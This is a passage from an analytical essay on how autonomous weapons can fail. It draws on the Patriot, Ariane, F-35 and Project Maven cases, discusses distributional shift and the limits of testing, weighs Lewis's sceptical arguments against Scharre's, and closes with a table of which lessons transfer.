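If the engineers had corrected a mistake like the one that killed the Tornado's crew, they would have created a failure like the one at Dhahran. They could see the problem immediately in a model with two numbers, but real models can have millions.

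Changing hand-written software can also have side effects, as the incomplete change to the Patriot's time conversions apparently did. Regression testing may even be easier for a trained model, because engineers can run the new version on every stored example and compare the answers. But the tests still miss situations that nobody has thought to include.

The limits of a trained model are also harder to state. A tester can find out that longitude changes sign at 180° and try both sides. But nobody has chosen the point at which mud, snow or an unfamiliar camera angle will make a model misidentify a vehicle in a photograph. *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021) explains that such models are especially likely to fail when conditions differ, sometimes only subtly, from those in their training data. Engineers call this difference "distributional shift".

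It can make good test results misleading. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model is right 99 percent of the time on familiar scenes and 60 percent on unfamiliar ones. If 1 percent of the test scenes are unfamiliar, its overall accuracy is

0.99 × 99% + 0.01 × 60% = 98.6%.

If the army then sends the weapon to a region where half the scenes are unfamiliar, its accuracy falls to 79.5 percent. The error rate rises from about 1 in 70 to 1 in 5, even though the model has not changed since it passed the tests.

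According to ARI, the image-recognition models in Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for finding objects in drone and satellite images, had learned mainly from pictures of the Middle East and Afghanistan. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and the Americans tried to use Maven to monitor refugee movements there, the models were of little use until engineers added satellite images of Ukraine to the training data. ARI's account is second-hand, from an interview with Katrina Manson, who wrote a book about Maven, and it gives no error rates.

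ARI uses the Maven example to argue that trained models fail without warning. But Maven's users evidently noticed that it was failing and had time to retrain it. An autonomous weapon with the same fault might have destroyed something before anyone noticed. The example therefore gives more support to the claim that models trained in one place can fail in another than to the claim that such failures are always hidden.

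An operator also cannot rely on a model's confidence score. CNAS cites a 2015 experiment in which image-recognition models labeled images resembling static or wavy lines as animals or other objects with more than 99.6 percent confidence. Later models may be much better, but the result shows that a high confidence score does not necessarily mean conditions are normal.

A model that fails in an unfamiliar place resembles some older software faults more than ARI suggests. ARI says such a model is functioning "exactly as designed", unlike software with a bug, but so was software with specification faults, such as the Ariane 4 code that engineers reused in the Ariane 5. Arnold and Toner divide machine learning failures into three kinds, and each resembles something in the older cases. In a robustness failure, unexpected inputs cause the malfunction, as at the date line. In a specification failure,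 the rule leaves out part of what the designers wanted, as the F-35's rule for detecting the ground did. In an assurance failure, nobody can adequately monitor or control the system while it is running, as in the last seconds at Hill.

Testing has to change more than these categories do. Lewis points out that the usual military tests are meant for software that follows fixed rules. Some systems could also keep learning in service, so the version in use might differ from the one testers approved. UNIDIR found in 2016 that nobody could formally prove how a machine-learning system would behave, though researchers may have made progress since. It also noted that Google had tested its self-driving cars over more than two million kilometres on real roads and still wanted considerably more testing. It is hard to imagine an equivalent for weapons, because testers cannot stage realistic combat on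 that scale.

ARI wants manufacturers to publish a standard description of each model before the Pentagon signs a contract. The description would cover the model's training data, known weaknesses and suitable uses, so manufacturers would have to write down their operating assumptions. At Dhahran, a document stating that the system had been tested for only a few hours at a time might have led somebody to order regular restarts.

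Machine learning adds new risks but does not remove the older ones. A weapon that uses a trained model to recognise targets still has to keep time, track its position and control its flight, and programmers usually write the software for these tasks. General Atomics blamed the loss of the YFQ-42A on the autopilot, not its AI pilot.

### The sceptics' case

Lewis thinks people who voice the usual fears about autonomous weapons ignore how armed forces work. Engineers and testers have to approve a weapon, lawyers review it, commanders choose where to use it, and rules of engagement limit what it may attack. If a system can reliably distinguish a hypersonic missile from an airliner but not an insurgent from a farmer with a gun, commanders can use it only for missile defense. He compares some popular worries to BP's safety rules, which required employees to put lids on their coffee cups in the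 years before the Deepwater Horizon disaster.

He has evidence that procedures can work. In Afghanistan, analysts studied several hundred incidents in which the American-led coalition had harmed civilians. Commanders then changed their guidance and tactics, for example by planning operations so that troops would be less likely to need artillery or air strikes. The coalition then caused fewer civilian casualties.

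This is a fair correction to stories in which a weapon goes off on its own. But several layers of protection are much less safe if they all depend on the same assumption. At Dhahran, the designers, the project office and the people who wrote the warning all assumed that Patriot batteries would run for short periods. The improvements in Afghanistan also came after hundreds of visible mistakes, and a latent fault may not cause any visible mistakes early on.

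Lewis's own list of risks includes missing human overrides, lost communications and inadequate tests, so he and Scharre agree on more than their conclusions suggest. He does not discuss faults shared by many copies of a system, which is the part of Scharre's argument that the cases support best.

Some of Lewis's reassurance is also out of date. He wrote in 2018 that military AI would consist of narrow tools for specific tasks. ARI cites reports that American forces used Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, as part of Maven in the 2026 war with Iran. It adds that there were targeting errors in that war, but does not show that software caused any of them. It also says it is unclear whether analysts could properly check the system's recommendations.

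A stronger objection is that automation may prevent more mistakes than it adds. Misidentification by people is a significant cause of civilian deaths, and Lewis thinks AI could reduce it. If so, refusing to use autonomous weapons would also lead to deaths. He suggests judging a weapon by whether it puts civilians at less risk than a human soldier would.

He is right to ask for a comparison, but it has to include rare failures that affect many weapons. Suppose that people attack the wrong target in 10 of every 1,000 engagements and an autonomous weapon does so in only 4. Over 1,000 engagements, the weapon would prevent six mistakes. Now suppose that it also has a hidden fault that sometimes causes 100 wrong attacks at once. If q is the chance of this happening in any one engagement, the weapon remains safer on average only if

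100 × q < 0.006,

which means less than once in about 16,700 engagements. By the 3/n rule, testers would need 50,000 engagements without such a failure to be 95 percent confident of that. The conditions would also have to vary as much as they do in war. Patriot batteries made only 11 engagements in the whole 2003 invasion.

Simulations could supply many more engagements, but they might leave out the condition that causes an accident. The calculation shows that an army could have good evidence that a weapon makes fewer everyday mistakes than people do, and almost none about whether it is safer overall. It does not show that autonomous weapons would be more dangerous than people. Newer technology has not always been safer in practice. Lewis reports that analysts in Afghanistan were surprised to find that drones were more likely than crewed aircraft to harm civilians, although people controlled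 those drones remotely.

Sceptics can also object that all seven cases are failures. A study of only crashed aircraft would make flying look more dangerous than it is, because it would leave out the flights that landed safely. Cases chosen this way can show that a type of failure is possible, such as one fault disabling six jets, but not how often it happens or whether it is more common in autonomous weapons than in others.

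Looking at successes would give a more hopeful picture. CNAS describes SUBSAFE, the safety programme that the US Navy created after losing the submarine *Thresher* in 1963. Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat. At that rate it would have lost about 13 more in the next 40 years, but it lost one, which had not been certified under the programme.

Other improvements in submarines probably account for some of this, and the programme mainly covered design, materials and workmanship, not software. Scharre doubts that every force with autonomous weapons could match the discipline of one small part of the US Navy, and notes that Soviet and Russian submarines had far more accidents. His doubt seems reasonable. Still, SUBSAFE is good evidence that an organisation can make a dangerous military technology much safer, even if accidents remain possible.

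The bias towards failures therefore weakens some parts of Scharre's argument more than others. A few clear examples are enough to support his claims that faults survive testing and that copies of a system share them. But his claim that serious accidents are inevitable over a long enough period depends on how often such accidents occur, and these cases don't provide a rate.

### What transfers

The table applies these judgements to the main claims that people might draw from the seven cases.

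| Claim about autonomous weapons | Does it transfer from the cases? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Faults in clocks, navigation and flight controls can survive testing | Fully | Autonomous weapons need the same kinds of written software |
| Identical copies can fail together | Fully | Copies of a trained model have the same parameters, so they share its errors |
| Operating assumptions can go out of date | Fully | A new region or enemy can make training data unsuitable, just as the Gulf War made the Patriot's assumptions wrong |
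| Cheap boundary tests can find hidden faults | In part | They work for written code, but nobody can list all the limits of a trained model |
| One correction can repair every copy | In part | Retraining can correct one error and introduce others |
| People can limit the harm | In part | They need time, accurate information and controls that still work |
| A hidden fault will make a weapon attack the wrong target | Not at all | It is plausible, but none of the seven cases shows it |
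| An enemy will trigger a fault deliberately | Not at all | No enemy did so in these cases |
| Autonomous weapons will have more accidents than people | Not at all | The cases include only failures and give no rates to compare |
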